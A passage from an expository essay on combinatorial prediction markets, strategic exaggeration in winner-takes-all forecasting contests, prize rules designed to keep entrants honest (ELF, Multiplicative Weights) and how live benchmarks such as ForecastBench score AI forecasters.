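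The network also restricts which bets traders can make. A bet on questions that share a cluster fits into the existing network, but a bet on questions that don't share one needs a new link, which may enlarge the clusters and slow the market's calculations. SciCast let users add links but required a larger minimum bet for links that needed more computing.

Users of these markets also had to be able to cover their losses. Suppose a user raises the probability of a policy given that A wins from 0.5 to 0.9, and lowers its probability given that B wins from 0.5 to 0.1. Either bet could lose 1.61 times b, but only one of them can count, so the user needs to set aside 1.61 times b rather than twice that. This requirement also limits how far a user can move a price. A user whose points equal half of b can raise a price of 0.5 to only 0.70, even if it believes 0.9, so the price falls short of the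 user's true marginal even though the score is strictly proper.

Users mostly played for points. Hanson, Twardy and colleagues note in *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* that DAGGRE paid its users but not for performance. SciCast found that small payments for activity produced large bursts of trading, while badges and thank-you notes had little effect. In November 2014, SciCast began a four-month accuracy contest that offered $2,250 to each of the top 15 participants and $225 to each of the next 135. Moving from 16th place to 15th was therefore worth $2,025, an incentive that is not part of the market scoring rule.

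The published evidence on accuracy is favourable but limited. Charles Twardy, who led DAGGRE, wrote in a comment on *Sign up for DAGGRE to improve science and technology forecasting* that it did substantially better than a simple pool of opinions and a simple market, but he gave no figures. IARPA, the funding agency, advertised that SciCast exceeded accuracy benchmarks "by up to 40%", which is the best case, not the average. Neither statement separates the benefit of conditional bets from that of having many forecasters and a market maker, and DAGGRE ran for its first year without conditional bets.

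Laskey and colleagues measured computing time and memory in detail but did not report what share of edits were conditional. SciCast hardly ever used its approximation for users whose bets overlapped too much for its exact method, which suggests indirectly that few users built elaborate chains of linked bets. Trading was also sparse compared with the number of possible links. A hundred questions form 4,950 pairs, and DAGGRE received about 80 forecasts a day across all its questions. The market still quotes a probability for every pair, and users can't tell from the price whether anyone has ever bet on that pair.

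### Prices that do not fit together

A market that can't compute exact prices may approximate them, but the payments then no longer cancel as they should. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* warned that errors in calculating probabilities could turn a market into a "money pump". If the prices are incoherent, traders can make a Dutch book against the market and repeat the bets until the error is fixed. According to *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing* (2020), such errors can cost the market maker a large or even infinite amount.

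Commercial exchanges often avoid the joint distribution. On Kalshi, a US exchange for bets on events, a customer who wants a combination asks dealers for a price. *ParlayMarket* (Rana, Nadkarni and colleagues, 2026) reports 33 of these quotes for pairs made up of one basketball result and one tennis result, which should be nearly independent. Every quote was higher than the product of the two single prices. Thirteen were higher than the price of the cheaper single bet, even though a pair can't be more probable than either result alone. The quotes were asking prices that included the dealers' margins, so they don't prove that the dealers' beliefs were incoherent, but they show that the price of a combination can be a poor guide to its probability.

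Rana and colleagues propose an automatic market maker that learns a joint distribution from bets. It uses one number for each event and one for each pair of events, so it leaves out dependence that appears only among three or more. Its prices are coherent because they all come from this one distribution, apart from approximation errors in large markets.

In their simulations, the new market maker lost less than any alternative that was not given the true distribution, provided traders could bet on every combination. When traders could bet only on single events, it lost the most, up to about 0.18 per round compared with 0.02 to 0.06 for the others, because it had to estimate how the events were linked from bets that carry little information about dependence.

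They also replayed 5,436 real combination bets on one day's basketball games in March 2026. Acting as the dealer, the model accepted 3,973 of them and made about $114,000. Dealers would have made about $244,000 on the full set at the prices customers had paid, though with more risk per dollar earned. This is weak evidence about the accuracy of the model's probabilities, because it covers a single day and a dealer can make money from a wide margin as well as from a good forecast.

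### Traders with outside stakes

An outside stake in the outcome doesn't by itself distort the report of a trader who maximises expected money, because the report doesn't change what the stake is expected to pay. But a risk-averse trader might use the market as insurance. For example, a company that would lose money if a policy became law might bet that the policy will pass, pushing the price above the company's own probability. Hanson acknowledges that, without further assumptions, an observer can't separate a person's probabilities from how much they value money in each outcome.

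Traders may also have a stake in the price. Suppose a campaign believes that A has a 0.5 chance but wants A to look like the favourite. In a log market with b set at $1,000, moving the price from 0.5 to 0.7 costs the campaign $87 on average. If the market links the ten policies to the election, the same trade also raises each of their probabilities from 0.5 to 0.66, so the campaign distorts eleven marginals for the same $87. Anyone who believes the true figure is 0.5 can expect to earn $87 by moving the price back, but someone has to notice the distortion first, and DAGGRE had only about 20 active users a day for its 100 questions.

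## Contests that reward only the winner

SciCast's accuracy contest gave entrants near a prize cut-off a reason to care about rank as well as accuracy. A winner-takes-all contest goes further by rewarding only the entrant with the best total score, so second place earns no more than last. An entrant who is unlikely to win by reporting honestly can therefore gain from a report that worsens its expected total but makes the total vary more. This holds even if the organiser uses a strictly proper score on every question and adds the scores correctly.

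### The election gamble

Suppose ten entrants forecast the election and the ten policies, and all know the true probabilities. An honest entrant reports 0.5 on all eleven questions and has an average Brier loss of 0.25, whatever the outcomes. If everyone is honest, all ten tie, and a random draw gives each a 10% chance of the prize.

Now suppose one entrant reports 1 for a win by A and 0.9 for every policy. Its average loss is about 0.08 if A wins and 0.75 if B wins, so its expected loss is 0.42, much worse than 0.25. But it beats all nine honest rivals if A wins and no more than three policies fail, which happens about 49% of the time.

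Nine identical rivals are easy to beat, though. An entrant who reports 0.51 for A and 0.5 for everything else beats them whenever A wins. Real rivals disagree, and the best of them has usually had some luck. The last column of the table shows what happens if each of the nine rivals instead reports 0.4 or 0.6 at random on every question.

| Entrant's report | Chance of beating nine honest rivals | Chance of beating nine noisy rivals |
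|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on everything | 10% (by the draw) | 6% |
| 0.51 for A, 0.5 for each policy | 50% | 3% |
| 1 for A, 0.5 for each policy | 50% | 17% |
| 1 for A, 0.9 for each policy | 49% | 47% |

Only the full gamble works well against both sets of rivals, and it works because the questions are linked. On eleven independent coin tosses, an entrant making the same reports would beat the noisy rivals only 5% of the time, because it would need to be lucky on many separate questions. In the election example, the entrant mainly needs A to win, so its chance would stay near 50% even if the contest added a thousand more policies that depend on the same election.

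Other entrants will also take up the gamble. If five entrants bet on A in this way and five make the mirror-image bet on B, each again has a 10% chance of winning, so nobody has gained. But an entrant who went back to honest reports would win only about 1% of the time. The average of the ten reports on each question is still 0.5, but every report is false, including the winner's.

### Exaggeration

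In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) showed that forecasters who care about both their own proper score and beating a rival should typically exaggerate, moving their reports towards 0 or 1.

The incentive to misreport is strongest when only rank matters. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability 0.7 and thinks its one rival is equally likely to report more or less than that, whatever the outcome. If it reports 0.7, it has a 50% chance of winning, because it wins if the rival reports less and the event happens, or if the rival reports more and the event doesn't. If it reports 1, it wins whenever the event happens, so its chance rises to 70%.

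A reader who takes the exaggerated reports at face value will think a well-calibrated forecaster is overconfident. Lichtendahl and Winkler show that a decision maker who knows how forecasters exaggerate can correct for it, but only if the reports still contain some information about the belief. In the example where only rank matters, a forecaster would report 1 for any belief above 0.5, so nobody could tell a belief of 0.6 from one of 0.95.

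### Entrants who tried to win

In early 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander and two colleagues asked 508 people for probabilities on 71 yes/no questions about the coming year, and scored them with the log score. According to the entry form, people had no strategic advantage in giving anything but honest predictions. Alexander's *Who Predicted 2022* (2023) includes an account by the winner that contradicts this claim.

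The winner, Ryan Kupyn, a forecasting researcher at Amazon, wrote that he had structured his answers to maximise his chance of winning. He thought other entrants were underrating the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine, and that an invasion would also affect inflation, share prices and cryptocurrencies. He therefore gave higher probabilities on these questions than he would have given "in isolation", reasoning that "last place was no worse than second". He thought he would have done much worse than the average entrant if Russia had not invaded.

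This is the same gamble as in the election example, but with real questions. Kupyn's success doesn't show how much the exaggeration helped, because he also honestly believed an invasion was more likely than others thought, and he credited luck too. The published account doesn't give his undistorted probabilities, so readers can't calculate how those probabilities would have scored.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who finished eighth, wrote in the name field of the entry form that he was being overconfident on purpose because he cared only about the chance of doing very well. He added that he would have been honest if Alexander had asked for honesty instead of promising the winner "eternal glory". Two of the top eight forecasters admitted to distorting their answers. Others may have done so without admitting it, and those whose gambles failed would have had less occasion to explain themselves.

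Kaggle, a website that hosts data science contests, has a longer record of such behaviour. In its contest on US men's college basketball, entrants gave a probability for every possible pairing of the 68 teams, and their log score counted only the games actually played. In 2016 only the top five won money, from $10,000 for first place to $1,000 for fifth.

A bet on one team is a bet on linked questions, because a team that is better than people think will tend to win several games. In 2015, Juho Kokkala took a published set of forecasts called "Steal This Entry" and raised Kentucky's win probabilities to 1. The unaltered entry finished 42nd. Kentucky eventually lost, but according to the blog post *To Gamble or Not To Gamble, That is the Question* (2016), Kokkala would probably have finished in the top two if the team had kept winning.

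Andrew Landgraf, a statistician who won in 2017, said in an interview quoted in *Wisdom of Week 20* (2017) that he had modelled both the games and his rivals' entries, using submissions from an earlier year. He simulated the tournament and its leaderboard 10,000 times and chose the pair of entries that most often produced a top-five finish. He estimated that his honest probabilities had a 15% chance of reaching the top five and the chosen pair a 25% chance. Part of that gain may come from having two entries instead of one. *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*, an article by his employer, Battelle, reports that he beat more than 440 competitors and describes the goal as maximising luck.

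There is little evidence on how common such adjustments are. Arfa and Femiano (2015) report in *Predicting the NCAA Basketball Tournament for Fun and Profit* that most of the teams at the top and the bottom of the 2015 ranking had manually adjusted a few games. This pattern makes sense because entrants who gamble should end up at both ends of a ranking, but we can't tell from it how many entrants in the middle did the same.

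*Fail Better, Then Finish 21st* (LaRock, 2026) reports that by 2026 the contest had 3,485 entries and used the Brier score. Gambling is less risky under the Brier score because it punishes confident mistakes less heavily than the contest's earlier scoring rule did.

### Why the most accurate forecaster often loses

Honest mistakes also add variance, so a contest can reward inaccurate forecasters even if they have no strategy. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2021) simulated contests with 100 independent questions and 300 entrants. Each entrant had a typical error, from 0 for the best to 0.3 for the worst, and reported the true probability plus or minus that error at random.

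The more accurate of two entrants usually beat the other. For example, an entrant with errors of 0.1 beat one with errors of 0.15 in 78% of contests. But the winner of the whole contest most often ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the most accurate entrants never won.

Aldous explains this with 100 questions that each have a true probability of 0.5. A perfect forecaster has a total Brier loss of exactly 25. Someone who reports 0.4 or 0.6 at random has an expected loss of 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, so they have roughly a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. Reporting 0.3 or 0.7 raises the expected loss to 29, but also raises the standard deviation to 1.83. Among 300 entrants, a few will be lucky enough to score around 23. The best forecasters all make nearly the same predictions, so they get nearly the same score and have little chance of an exceptional one.

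The paradox depends on some entrants being almost perfect. When Aldous gave the best entrant an error of 0.15 and the worst 0.45, more accurate entrants won more often, though the winners were still less concentrated among the best than one might expect. The model also assumes that entrants make independent errors, but people who read the same news tend to err in the same direction, which may leave fewer lucky outliers. Inside Science (2015) reported that Lopez and Matthews, who won Kaggle's first basketball contest in 2014, estimated their chance of winning at about 12% at most and their chance of finishing in the top ten at just under 50%.

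Kaggle entrant adamwlev found a similar pattern by simulating 900 entrants for the blog post *To Gamble or Not to Gamble in Kaggle's March Madness Competition*. All of them started with the true probabilities, and adamwlev then added more noise to some forecasts than to others. None of the 88 most accurate entrants won any money in 700 simulated tournaments. When the entrants exaggerated by different amounts instead, the one who didn't exaggerate earned the most, probably because nobody else was as cautious, so this entrant won whenever there were more upsets than expected. Whether exaggeration increases winnings therefore depends on what the rivals do.

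Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a contest in which one entrant knew the exact probability distribution for each of five numerical questions and competed with 30 others for a place in the top three. By chance alone, the entrant would have finished in the top three 9.7% of the time. It did so 13.5% of the time when it forecast honestly, 16.2% when it deliberately distorted one forecast, and 17.3% when it distorted two.

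One simulation used ten yes/no questions. Some skilled forecasters took their forecast closest to 50% and changed it to 0% or 100% at random. They reached the top five most often, ahead of forecasters who exaggerated every forecast slightly. Equally skilled forecasters who reported honestly reached the top five least often, behind even unskilled forecasters.

A platform can create these incentives without paying prizes. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website, selects "superforecasters" from its top 2%, and the title carries prestige. Sempere and Lawsen proved that the site's score was also improper, because when a question resolved early, the score gave full weight to the few days it had been open. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in the first two weeks of a year-long question and no chance after that, a forecaster maximizes their expected score by reporting 74% for those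 two weeks. Like Bracher, Sempere and Lawsen warn that forecasters may learn to distort their reports without intending to, and they add that those who happen to exaggerate may rise to the top of the rankings.

### Do more questions restore honesty?

The usual answer to these problems is to ask more questions, so that luck averages out. Sempere and Lawsen found that distorting a single numerical forecast helped much less once a contest had about ten questions. But *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) proves that, however many questions there are, a forecaster who is far better than its rivals can gain by hedging, which means moving its reports away from its true beliefs and towards its rivals' reports.

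They present this as refuting a common belief, citing Aldous's remark that "in the long run it is best to be 'honest'". Aldous was describing the expected score, and his remark is true of that. He also noted that an entrant who wants only to win does better with untruthful predictions.

In Monroe and colleagues' example, each event has a true probability of either p or 1 − p. One entrant knows which it is for every question. The rivals know nothing and report 0.5, or close to it. Take p = 0.1, so that the informed entrant is 90% sure of every answer, and call an answer a surprise if it goes against this entrant's expectation. If a share x of the answers are surprises, an entrant who gives every surprise a probability of r has an average Brier loss of

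x(1 − r)² + (1 − x)r² = x(1 − x) + (r − x)².

The first term on the right is the same for everyone, so the entrant whose r is closest to x wins. An honest report of 0.1 beats the rivals' 0.5 if fewer than 30% of the answers are surprises. A hedged report of 0.3 beats it if fewer than 40% are. So the hedged report wins whenever the honest one would, and also wins some contests the honest one would lose.

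The general proof uses the same idea in more dimensions. A list of m reports is a point in an m-dimensional cube, and each possible list of answers is a corner. The summed Brier loss is the squared distance from the point to the corner, so the entrant nearest the correct corner wins. The rivals are near the centre of the cube, and the hedged report is midway between the centre and the informed entrant's belief. If at most 30% of the answers are surprises, the correct corner is closer to the hedged report than to any rival, so the hedger wins. If at least 30% are surprises, that corner is closer to the hedged report than to the honest one, so the hedger wins whenever an honest report would have won.

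The extended version of the paper (2024) gives the full proof and allows every entrant to depart slightly from its belief, which requires a safety margin. The theorem's stated minimum is 21 questions, but its other conditions are much stricter and require about 2,300 when p is 0.1. Hedging can help on much shorter lists against rivals who report exactly 0.5.

The theorem shows that hedging helps, but the gain can be tiny. With 100 independent questions and p = 0.1, the honest entrant would lose to the uninformed rivals less than once in a million contests. Hedging matters more when the leader's advantage is smaller. If p is 0.4 and there are 50 questions, an honest entrant wins 77% of the time, compared with 84% for one who reports 0.45 and 90% for one who reports 0.49. With 500 questions, an honest entrant wins about 99% of the time, and one who reports 0.45 wins more than 99.9% of the time.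 Adding independent questions therefore doesn't remove the incentive to hedge, but can make it so small that even a slight preference for accuracy would outweigh it.

Links between the questions can make it large again. Monroe and colleagues assume independent questions, but the geometric comparison holds for each possible set of answers, so it also applies to linked questions. Suppose the informed entrant's surprises tend to come together, so that 35 of the 100 answers are surprises in one contest out of five and only three or four are in the others, which still averages 10%. The honest entrant now loses 20% of contests to rivals who know nothing, while an entrant who reports 0.3 always wins.

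### Two well-matched rivals

Monroe and colleagues also found that two rivals stay nearly honest if each is unsure what the other will report and how their totals will compare, and believes its own chance of winning is roughly between 20% and 80%.

The argument looks at one question at a time. An entrant's chance of winning is an S-shaped function of its score on that question. Near the middle, the curve is almost a straight line, so maximising the chance of winning is almost the same as minimising the expected loss. Suppose the line has slope β and the curve stays within ε of it. Under the straight-line approximation, misreporting a probability by d lowers the chance of winning by βd², and the curve's deviation from the line can offset at most 2ε of that. The entrant therefore won't misreport by more than √(2ε/β).

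For example, suppose the difference between two evenly matched rivals' totals follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4, the smallest the theorem allows. The formula limits misreports to about 0.14. If the rivals' reports typically differ by 0.2, reaching that standard deviation takes about 400 independent questions. Halving the bound in the general guarantee takes about 16 times as many questions.

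More questions also undermine the other condition, because a rival who is even slightly worse has no realistic chance of winning a long enough contest. Forecasts will therefore be nearly honest only if there are enough questions to smooth out the results but not so many that the winner is obvious in advance.

The result doesn't cover the election gamble, because the proof gets a smooth curve by adding up many independent score differences. When one election decides most of the answers, the totals fall into two separate groups, and adding policies doesn't merge them.

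It is also limited to two entrants. In a larger contest, each good forecaster has to beat the best score among all the others, which is probably a lucky one. Monroe and colleagues expect this to encourage exaggeration even among skilled forecasters, as in the Kaggle and 2022 contests. They conjecture that exaggeration doesn't help a weak forecaster facing a much better one on a very long list of questions, because they found no exaggeration that worked in numerical experiments.

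They also conjecture that, with enough questions, the best forecaster will usually win even if entrants misreport their probabilities. That might satisfy an organiser who only wants to find a good forecaster, but not one who wants to use the probabilities. Besides new prize rules, they suggest showing entrants less of the leaderboard during a contest, since those who know they are far ahead or far behind have the most reason to distort their forecasts.

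## Prize rules designed to keep contestants honest

Giving the whole prize to the entrant with the best total score distorts reports. An organiser can instead use the scores to set each entrant's chance of winning, then draw the winner at random. If the chances depend on the scores in the right way, entrants maximise their chance of winning by maximising their expected score, which gives them a reason to report honestly.

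*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) proves that a contest needs some randomness to make honest reporting strictly better than any other report. Without randomness, if the rivals' reports are fixed, a report on one yes/no question can have only four results: the entrant always wins, never wins, wins only on a yes, or wins only on a no. Since there are infinitely many probabilities to report, many of them must lead to the same result, so the honest one can't always be strictly better than the others. Adding questions increases the number of possible results, but that number stays finite.

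The obvious lottery, which gives each entrant a chance of winning proportional to its score (one minus the Brier loss), can reward dishonest reports. Suppose an entrant believes an event has probability 0.5 and its only rival reports 1. If the entrant reports 0.5, its chance of winning is 43% if the event happens and 100% if it doesn't, or 71% on average. If it reports 0.8, the average rises to 74%. The sum of everyone's scores depends on the outcome, so dividing by it has the same effect as the outcome-dependent weights in the first section.

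### A lottery for every question

Witkowski and colleagues' solution, Event Lotteries Forecasting (ELF), compares scores by subtraction. Each question awards one point, and with n entrants, each entrant's chance of getting it is

(1/n) × (1 + rivals' average Brier loss − own Brier loss).

These chances always add up to 1. For three entrants and one question, they are:

| Report | Chance of the point after a yes | Chance of the point after a no |
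|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 47% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 36% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 47% |

The organiser holds one such lottery per question, and the entrant with the most points wins the prize.

An entrant's report doesn't affect its rivals' losses, so it changes the entrant's chance of getting the point only by changing the entrant's own Brier loss. The entrant therefore has the best chance when it reports what it believes. In the table, if the first entrant believes 0.8, it expects to get the point 41% of the time. Exaggerating to 1 would lower this to 39.5%. This reasoning holds even if the entrant thinks its rivals know more than it does.

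The formula needs a score with a limited range, because an infinite loss would make an entrant's chance of winning negative. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, no strictly honest rule can always give the entrant with the better expected log score the better chance of winning.

In a contest with several questions, a point matters only if the race is close. When the questions are independent, the answer to one carries no information about how close the race is on the others, so the entrant should maximise its chance of getting each point. When the questions are linked, the value of a point can depend on the answer, because a yes on one question may mean that the entrant is far behind on the rest, and a no that it is far ahead.

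For example, suppose two entrants forecast 101 questions that each have a true probability of 0.5, and one of them reports 0.9 every time. The other's chance of winning is:

| Report on every question | Independent questions | All answers the same |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | 95% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 76% | 67% |

If all the answers are the same, an honest entrant gets each point with probability 0.38 when they are yes and 0.78 when they are no. Over 101 points, it almost always loses if the answers are yes and wins by far more than it needs to if they are no. Reporting 0.8 instead gives up some of its excess margin when the answers are no, but gives it a reasonable chance of winning when they are yes.

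### Multiplicative Weights

ELF also needs many questions to identify the best forecaster when there are many entrants. If one of 20 entrants is always exactly right and the other 19 are always completely wrong, the perfect entrant has only a 10% chance of winning each point, compared with 4.7% for each of the others. On a short list of questions, one of the 19 will often win more points by luck.

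Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, therefore proposed a single draw based on total scores. They used Multiplicative Weights, a standard machine learning method for choosing between sources of advice. If entrant i has a total Brier loss of Lᵢ, its chance of winning is

e^(−ηLᵢ) / (e^(−ηL₁) + … + e^(−ηLₙ)),

where η is a small positive number that the organiser fixes in advance. Suppose two entrants have total losses of 20 and 25. With η = 1, the better one wins 99% of the time, so the contest is close to winner-takes-all. With η = 0.1 it wins 62% of the time, and with η = 0.0025 only 50.3%.

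A small η keeps reports nearly honest because one question can change an entrant's total loss by at most 1, and so the exponent by at most η. Over such a short distance the exponential curve is almost a straight line:

e^(−ηx) ≈ 1 − ηx.

The entrant's chance of winning therefore falls almost in proportion to its loss on that question, so the entrant does best by minimising its expected loss.

The slight curvature that remains has the effect of weighting yes and no outcomes differently, by a factor of at most e^(3η). With η = 0.0025, that factor is 1.0075, which could move the report of an entrant who believes 0.5 to about 0.502. For independent questions, Frongillo and colleagues prove that if a report is more than 4η (here 0.01) from the entrant's belief, some other report gives a better chance of winning whatever the rivals do.

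The price of a small η is that the contest needs a very long list of questions to find a good forecaster. The table gives numbers of independent questions that the proofs guarantee are enough for the winner's expected Brier loss per question to be within 0.1 of the best entrant's, with 95% confidence:

| Rule | 20 entrants | 1,000 entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Best total wins, if everyone is honest | 1,200 | 2,000 |
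| ELF | 70,000 | 5.6 million |
| Multiplicative Weights | 134,000 | 212,000 |

These are upper bounds, so fewer questions may be enough in practice. But the accuracy standard is also lenient. On fair coin tosses, a forecaster who always says 0.8 scores only 0.09 worse than one who always says 0.5, so it would count as good enough. For comparison, the basketball tournament in Kaggle's contest has only 67 games.

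### Blocks of linked questions

The proofs for both rules assumed independent questions. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2025) gave the first guarantees for linked questions, using Multiplicative Weights. The paper limits the links with a condition called (b, c)-block correlation. Each question must have a block of at most b questions, including itself, such that learning the answers to all questions outside the block would change that question's probability by less than c. Questions within a block may be linked in any way, and blocks may overlap.

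The proof of near-honesty covers one question at a time, with the answers outside that question's block held fixed. The answers inside the block can change each entrant's total by up to b, instead of 1, so the weights after a yes and after a no can differ by a factor of up to e^(3bη). Fixing the outside answers also moves the entrant's belief by up to c. Every sensible report is therefore within (3b + 1)η + c of the true marginal, provided η is below 1/(3b).

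The main theorem says how many questions are enough to find a good forecaster. With n entrants, a tolerance of ε and a confidence of 1 − δ, the contest needs

400 b² ln(8n/δ) / ε²

questions, with η = ε/(80b) and c no larger than ε/20. For 20 entrants, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this is about 323,000 questions if they are independent (b = 1). This is more than the 134,000 in the table because the new proof is more general and less tight. Blocks of five need 25 times as many questions, or about 8 million.

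The factor of 25 may be too pessimistic. If the questions came in separate groups of five identical copies, each group would carry as much information as one question, so five times as many questions should be enough. The theorem also has to cover blocks that overlap. Frongillo and colleagues don't know whether their condition is necessary or only sufficient.

One of their examples is a "sticky random walk", a series of yes/no questions in which each answer tends to repeat the one before. Suppose it does so with probability 0.6. The natural block for a question consists of the question and its nearest neighbours on either side. The answers beyond the block still carry some information:

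| Block size | Largest change in probability from outside answers |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.008 |
| 7 | 0.002 |

The paper's threshold of about 0.021 for blocks of three appears to be too low. For a tolerance of 0.1, the theorem allows a change of at most 0.005, so the blocks must contain seven questions. Even this mild stickiness raises the requirement to about 16 million questions.

Elections are an even harder case. Frongillo and colleagues suggest treating all the congressional races in one state as a block and using c to account for the national mood. California has 52 House seats, so the formula would require about 870 million races, but the House has only 435. The results in the other 49 states would also have to change the probabilities in a Californian race by less than half a percentage point, which is implausible for a close race in a year with a national swing.

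### Honesty without a good winner

Those enormous numbers are needed to find a good forecaster. The limit on misreporting doesn't depend on the number of questions, so an organiser who wants only honest marginals can treat a set of linked questions as one block. For the election and its ten policies, b is 11 and c can be as close to zero as you like. Setting η to 0.0003 then keeps every sensible report within about 0.01 of the true marginal.

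However, Multiplicative Weights with η = 0.0003 makes the prize almost a pure lottery. When the prize went to the best total score, gambling on candidate A raised an entrant's chance of winning against nine honest rivals from 10% to 49%. Under Multiplicative Weights, the same gamble lowers it to 9.995%. Honesty is the better choice, but few people would put any effort into a forecast to gain 0.005 percentage points.

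Witkowski and colleagues offer a better option for linked questions. The organiser averages each entrant's ELF chances over all the questions and holds a single lottery instead of awarding points. (They call this version ELF and the points version I-ELF, though later papers call the points version ELF.) An average of expected scores doesn't depend on how the questions are linked, so entrants maximise their chance of winning by reporting their true probabilities, whatever the set of questions. In the election example, the gamble lowers the entrant's chance of winning from 10% to 8.3%.

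This rule isn't good at finding the best forecaster either. No entrant's chance of the prize can exceed 2/n, however many questions there are.

### Cases that no rule can rescue

Sometimes the answers don't contain enough information to identify the best forecaster. Suppose all the questions are certain to have the same answer, and one entrant reports 0.4 on each while the other reports 0.6. The organiser will see either all yeses or all noes. Witkowski and colleagues use this case to prove that no rule can reliably find the best forecaster under every kind of dependence. The best guarantee any rule can give here is a 60% chance of choosing the right entrant, whether the true probability is 0.4 or 0.6.

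A set of questions can also look much more varied than it is. In an example from Frongillo and colleagues, nature first picks a hidden bias of 1/4 or 3/4, each with probability 1/2. Every question then resolves yes with that probability, independently of the others. The marginal for every question is 1/2. Suppose three entrants report 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 on everything. Their expected Brier losses per question are:

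| Report | If the bias is 1/4 | If the bias is 3/4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.1875 | 0.4375 | 0.3125 |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3/4 | 0.4375 | 0.1875 | 0.3125 |

The honest entrant has the best average but is second in both cases. If the best total wins, the honest entrant has a 22% chance of winning with ten questions and less than 1% with 100. Adding questions lowers this chance because the rival who guessed the bias becomes more likely to come first. Multiplicative Weights has the same problem on a long list of questions. This example satisfies block correlation with a c below 1/4 only if the blocks contain nearly all the questions.

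A more sophisticated rule wouldn't help. If about a quarter of the answers are yes, the organiser can't tell whether a hidden bias was chosen at random or every question was independent with a probability of 1/4. The best forecaster would report 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. The organiser also can't rule out that an entrant who reported 1/4 had good evidence about the bias. Frongillo and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees depend on treating anything nobody could have known as chance. The election example has the same structure, with the winner as the hidden bias.

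### Why organisers have not adopted these rules

Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *WOMAC* that they know of no meaningful competition that has used ELF or Multiplicative Weights. They think an important reason is that organisers don't want to choose winners at random. An entrant who has the best score but loses the draw is likely to feel cheated.

The guarantees also require every entrant to believe that the questions satisfy block correlation with the same b and c. An entrant who thinks the questions all depend on one hidden cause may still gain by misreporting. Entrants may also waste time looking for small advantages. The 2021 paper suggests discouraging this with an even smaller η, which requires more questions.

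Srinivasan and colleagues propose WOMAC, a rule without a lottery. It scores entrants against a combination of their rivals' forecasts that fits the outcomes well, such as the average forecast of the top scorers. If an event with a true probability of 0.05 happens, WOMAC compares a forecaster who said 0.06 with an estimate of perhaps 0.04 instead of with 1. On real forecasting data, WOMAC predicted entrants' performance on new questions better than the usual ranking did. But they haven't proved that it keeps entrants honest, and their theory assumes that the questions are independent. In the election example, the top scorers after a win for A would be those who had bet on A, so WOMAC would probably reward the same gamble.

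Dividing the prize money among the entrants avoids the lottery and works for linked questions. The organiser uses the ELF formula to calculate each entrant's chance of winning on each question, averages those chances, and pays the entrant that fraction of the pot. The payments always add up to the whole pot, and an entrant maximises its expected payment by reporting its true marginals. With a pot of $20,000 and 20 entrants, an entrant whose average Brier loss is 0.05 lower than its rivals' average gets $1,050, while one that matches its rivals' average gets $1,000.

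Such small differences reward skill only weakly, and Witkowski and colleagues note that one large prize attracts more attention and costs less to administer. A single lottery with the same chances keeps the large prize. It also works for entrants who dislike risk, because they can change only their chance of winning.

For prediction markets that use play money, Witkowski and colleagues mention drawing the winner at random, with each trader's chance proportional to their final balance. This encourages traders to maximise their expected balance if the total amount of play money is fixed. In a market like SciCast, the total depends on the outcomes because the market maker can gain or lose points. Dividing each balance by that total would therefore bring back some of the distortion caused by making chances of winning proportional to score.

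## Live benchmarks for AI forecasters

Organisers have not adopted the prize rules in the previous section, and the main rankings of AI forecasters still use sums and averages of proper scores. These rankings come from benchmarks, standard tests for comparing AI models. A live benchmark asks about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers in its training data. Three of the best known are ForecastBench, Metaculus' tournaments for forecasting bots, and Prophet Arena, all of which ask many linked questions.

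### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute has run ForecastBench since 2024. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes rounds of 500 yes/no questions every two weeks. Half are market questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One asks whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The other half are dataset questions, which software generates from templates and regularly updated data on armed conflict, the economy, the weather, share prices and Wikipedia pages.

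*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a critique of the benchmark, reports that models give one forecast for each market question but up to eight for each dataset question. A round of 500 questions can therefore produce 2,250 forecasts. The forecasts for each dataset question cover different future dates, so they are closely linked. For instance, if a share price follows a random walk, "will it be higher in 90 days?" and "will it be higher in 180 days?" have the same answer 75% of the time.

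The original design also tested how language models handled dependence between questions. Models answered 1,000 questions per round, 500 of them about combinations of two other questions, such as whether both events would happen. ForecastBench (2025), a presentation by the benchmark's team, explains that human participants didn't answer these, so the organisers filled in the human answers by treating the two questions as independent, which put people at a disadvantage. If someone correctly gave 0.5 to A winning the election and 0.5 to a policy becoming law, the organisers would have recorded 0.25 for both happening, although the true probability is 0.45. The current rounds contain only single questions, so ForecastBench no longer measures dependence.

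A model's overall ForecastBench score is the plain average of its market score and its dataset score, so a question's influence depends on how many questions of its type have resolved. The human benchmark is a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, who made their forecasts in July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions and 521 of their dataset questions had resolved, so each market question counted about nine times as much as a dataset question.

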